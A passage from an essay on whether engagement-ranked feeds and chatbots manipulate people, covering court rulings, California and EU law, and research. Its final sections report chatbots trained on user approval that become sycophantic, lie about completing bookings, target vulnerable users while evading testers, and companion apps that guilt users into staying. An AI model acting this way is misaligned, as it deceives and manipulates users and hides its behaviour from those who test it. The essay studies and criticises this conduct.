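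This removes the need for a manipulator, but we still have to identify the injustice. If the voter watches because she finds railways interesting, there may be no injustice. The case is stronger if the company has evidence that many people stay longer than they want to, and keeps the design because it holds them. Nikita Bier said X had known that angry replies were producing more ragebait, an effect the company may not have wanted. Baron's apology sounds less strange, but much less adequate, if the person says, "I didn't mean to, but I knew it was happening and I was making money from it."

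So the best argument that Case D involves manipulation relies on both the exploited habits and the indifference to reasons. Indifference isn't enough by itself. The company is just as indifferent to whether the joiner learns anything, so his feed fails Klenk's earlier test of carelessness, but it is hard to see what he could complain about. The owner who secretly promotes the rail line is a much clearer manipulator, because he intends to produce a belief and hides what he is doing. If he labelled the feed as a campaign for the line, he would be more like the advocate in Case B.

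### Whether it only gives people what they want

Companies often reply that they are providing a service. In *Meta, Google, and TikTok sue California AG over teen social media law*, Silberling reports that a TikTok spokesperson told TechCrunch that bookshops, television networks and streaming services all choose material to suit their customers' tastes. Few people would accuse a bookseller of manipulation for remembering that a customer enjoys crime novels. Personalisation also saves people from searching through millions of clips, and it is somewhat patronising to tell adults that they don't really want what they choose every day.

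This is a good defence of the joiner's feed, because he chose it knowing how it works and still approves of it when he isn't watching. It is weaker for Case D, where the only evidence of what the voter wants is that she keeps watching. As the trials of real feeds showed, people may spend longer on a feed without valuing it more. The defence is also partly circular if the feed has helped create the tastes it satisfies.

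TikTok's lawyers give an example close to the joiner's feed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026), they describe a mother who has reviewed the app, linked her account to her 15-year-old daughter's, switched on a restricted mode, set a limit of 30 minutes a day and decided that a personalised feed is a good way for her daughter to discover musicians and science teachers. The time limit is part of what makes this a persuasive example of a feed that somebody has reason to endorse, because the mother trusts the feed to choose videos but not to decide when her daughter should stop.

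The owner who secretly promotes the rail line cannot defend this as giving users what they want, because he is showing them what he wants them to see.

### Whether it is like editing a newspaper

Companies also defend their feeds as editorial work. A newspaper editor chooses stories and decides which go on the front page, and may well choose some because they sell. Readers don't usually call this manipulation. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) agreed that the comparison can apply to social media.

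The case concerned laws in Florida and Texas. Texas barred large platforms from removing, demoting or labelling posts because of their viewpoint. The Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts, which hadn't examined everything the laws covered, but it explained why Texas would probably lose over Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. It relied on earlier rulings that Florida couldn't make a newspaper print a politician's reply to criticism and that Massachusetts couldn't make parade organisers include a group whose message they rejected. The Court reasoned that choosing and arranging other people's speech is a form of speech, even for a compiler that accepts nearly everything, and that a state can't override those choices to produce what it thinks is a better balance of opinion.

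The ruling protects unfair as well as fair editing, so it doesn't show that a feed is honest. A feed also differs from a front page. Everyone who buys the paper sees the same front page, so a rival can criticise it and a reader can complain to the editor about a particular choice. Nobody else sees the voter's feed, and no person at the company decided to put a given clip at the top.

The Court left open what happens when nobody exercises editorial judgement. In a footnote, it said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without applying independent content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that if people at a company decide to remove posts supporting a political candidate and write an algorithm to do it, the algorithm carries out their choice, which the First Amendment protects. She suggested that an algorithm that just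 shows users whatever it predicts they will like may be different.

This makes it hard for a company to use both defences for the same decision, because the more closely a feed follows what users seem to want, the less it expresses the company's own views. A company can still use each defence for a different part of the system. Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech from its News Feed in one quarter of 2021, which was an editorial decision even if engagement determined the order of the remaining posts.

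The First Amendment limits what governments may do to speakers, because governments are especially dangerous when they decide which messages people should hear. It was not meant to identify honest speakers, so it can give stronger protection to a feed that raises more concern about persuasion. The owner who secretly promotes the rail line would have a strong claim to protection because he is using the feed to send his own message, while the joiner's feed, which nobody objects to, would have a weaker one.

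### California's definition of an addictive feed

California has been testing the question the Supreme Court left open. Its Senate Bill 976, passed in 2024, bans platforms from giving children an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. As Nelson (2025) explains in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, a feed is addictive if it uses information provided by the user, or otherwise associated with her or her device, to recommend, select or prioritise media that users have created or shared. Several kinds of feed are exempt, including those that show only posts from creators she has asked to see.

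The definition doesn't mention engagement, time or loss of control. A child's version of the joiner's feed would therefore count as addictive even if she watched it for ten minutes a day. A feed ranked by the values she had said were important to her would probably count too. But a feed that showed every child in California the same infuriating clips would not, because it wouldn't use information about any of them. This line is practical for lawmakers because an inspector can check whether a feed uses personal data much more easily than whether it is compulsive. Judge Ryan Nelson, writing for a federal appeals court, rejected the complaint that "addictive" was too vague, because the law defines the term. He said the legislature could choose the label, whether or not it matched a scientific definition.

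New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 uses a very similar definition and also allows parents to consent. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules she proposed in September 2025.

NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged the California law. Nelson's court largely let it stand in September 2025, although it blocked a rule against showing children how many likes a post had received. Nelson described a spectrum of feed algorithms, from those that express a platform's message to those that reflect "users' revealed preferences". The court needed to know how a feed worked to place it on this spectrum, so it wanted the companies themselves to take part.

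Meta responded with its own lawsuit that November (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2025), and TikTok and Google also sued. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Davila (2026) rejected all three requests to block the rules on feeds because the companies hadn't shown that their feeds "convey an expressive message or reflect human editorial judgment" (MLex, *Meta, TikTok, Google denied injunction against Calif. social-media addiction law*, 2026). The judge refused again on 21 August (Field, *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*, 2026). The companies have appealed, and the Los Angeles Times expects a hearing in spring 2027.

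This is compatible with *Moody*. Texas wanted to change which views platforms could demote, while California doesn't restrict what they remove or what children can look up. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported California in the case, describes features that maximise engagement as a "content-agnostic" choice (EPIC (2026)). That is a good argument for treating the ranking as conduct rather than speech, but it may not fit every part of a real feed. X's formula responds mainly to behaviour, but the company's staff chose to discount posts by strangers and boost replies between friends. Few feeds respond *solely* to how users act, so an appeals court may have to decide how much human judgement is enough to make a ranking speech.

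### The newer California law and the Meta settlement

California went further in September 2026 with Assembly Bill 1709, which bans personalised feeds and autoplay for children under 16, even if their parents agree, with fines of up to $50,000 for each child affected. Google, Meta and TikTok sued on 4 November, arguing that the bill violates the First Amendment and a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* reports that no court had ruled on the new challenges by 6 November. Unless a court intervenes, the bill takes effect on 1 January 2027. From the same date, the older law requires companies to protect everyone they haven't reasonably determined to be an adult, instead of only those they know are children.

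TikTok uses the example of the careful mother against the newer law, where it is a stronger objection than against the older one, which would let her consent. Silberling reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that platforms will have to collect more information from everyone to check ages, and that the law will cut teenagers off from political activism.

American states have also gone to court over past harm. California and dozens of others sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to hook children and had misled the public about the dangers. A judge refused to dismiss the case before trial, and jury selection was due to begin on 12 August 2026, according to the California Attorney General's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win*. Meta settled that month. New York's attorney general said Meta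 could pay the states up to $17.1 billion, although part of that depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and making matching payments, which neither had agreed to do.

Under the settlement, users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and restrictions at night. Teenagers can choose a non-algorithmic feed, and parents can make it the default. These terms come closer than California's definition to capturing the difference between Case D and the joiner's feed, because they let people keep a ranked feed while making it easier to refuse one or to stop. But a settlement doesn't establish that the states' allegations were true.

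In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their apps since childhood. Her lawyers focused on the design of the apps instead of particular posts, partly because federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what users post.

The European Union relies more on making companies manage risks. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't use profiling, and to assess and reduce the risks their designs create. In February 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding, to which TikTok could respond, that the app's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations appeared to break these rules. Under Article 5 of the AI Act, the Commission would have had to show that TikTok had used a manipulative technique that distorted a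 particular decision. The Digital Services Act doesn't require this, which is an advantage in Case D, where it is hard to point to any one decision that the feed distorted.

### Chatbots that learn from approval

Chatbots can combine features of Cases A and D. The voter can ask a chatbot about the rail line, inspect its reasons and object to them, much as she could with a human adviser. But if its developer trained it to win her approval or keep her coming back, its answers depend on the same kind of reward as the feed does.

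Suppose half of a chatbot's users lean towards supporting a proposed rail line and half lean against it. A balanced answer gets a thumbs-up from 60 in 100 users, and an answer that agrees with the user gets one from 80. If the developer trains the chatbot on those ratings alone, it will learn to tell supporters that the line is a good idea and opponents that it is a bad one. Both groups may become more confident, although the chatbot's agreement is not evidence for either view.

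Approval is a better guide to an answer's quality when people can check the answer. Someone who asks for a train time will find out at the station whether it was right. Approval is a poor guide for political questions and personal advice, where people may never find out that a pleasing answer was wrong.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that AI assistants often gave answers that matched users' stated views. People, and the models trained to predict their preferences, rated a well-written flattering answer above a correct one in a significant minority of cases. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. The company said that an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the training that kept flattery in check.

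Chatbots trained on approval may learn worse behaviour than flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to lie about having completed a booking, and to encourage users with drug problems to take drugs, when this earned better ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to such tactics, a model could learn to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else.

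A tester who seems sensible might never see the manipulation, which is worrying for anyone who tests chatbots before release. Using another language model to filter out bad replies during training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The experiment shows that a developer who rewards approval can end up with a manipulative chatbot without intending to manipulate anyone. It doesn't show how often this happens in real products, because the simulated users responded as the researchers had designed them to.

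### Chatbots that resist goodbyes

Companies that make companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, have a more direct reason to hold users' attention, since many earn money from subscriptions. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) examines how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In more than a third of the 1,200 farewells analysed, the chatbot tried to delay the user, for example by making them feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss.

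In experiments with American adults, such replies increased engagement after people said goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. This is strong evidence against treating the extra messages as a revealed preference, because the users had just said they wanted to leave, and some wrote more only to object to the chatbot's reply. Such replies could also harm the company, because people who noticed the manipulation were more likely to say they would stop using the app.

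The researchers didn't have access to the apps' training, so we can't tell whether these replies came from engagement data, human conversation or instructions. One of the six apps, built to support mental health, didn't use the tactics at all, so companies can evidently avoid them.

A chatbot discussing the rail line could use the same trick. Suppose the voter says goodnight, and it replies that one fact about the line would change her mind. The fact may be true and relevant, and she can inspect it once she has heard it. But if the chatbot held the fact back to keep her talking, it used evidence as bait. An honest adviser would have told her earlier, or would tell her in one sentence and let her go.
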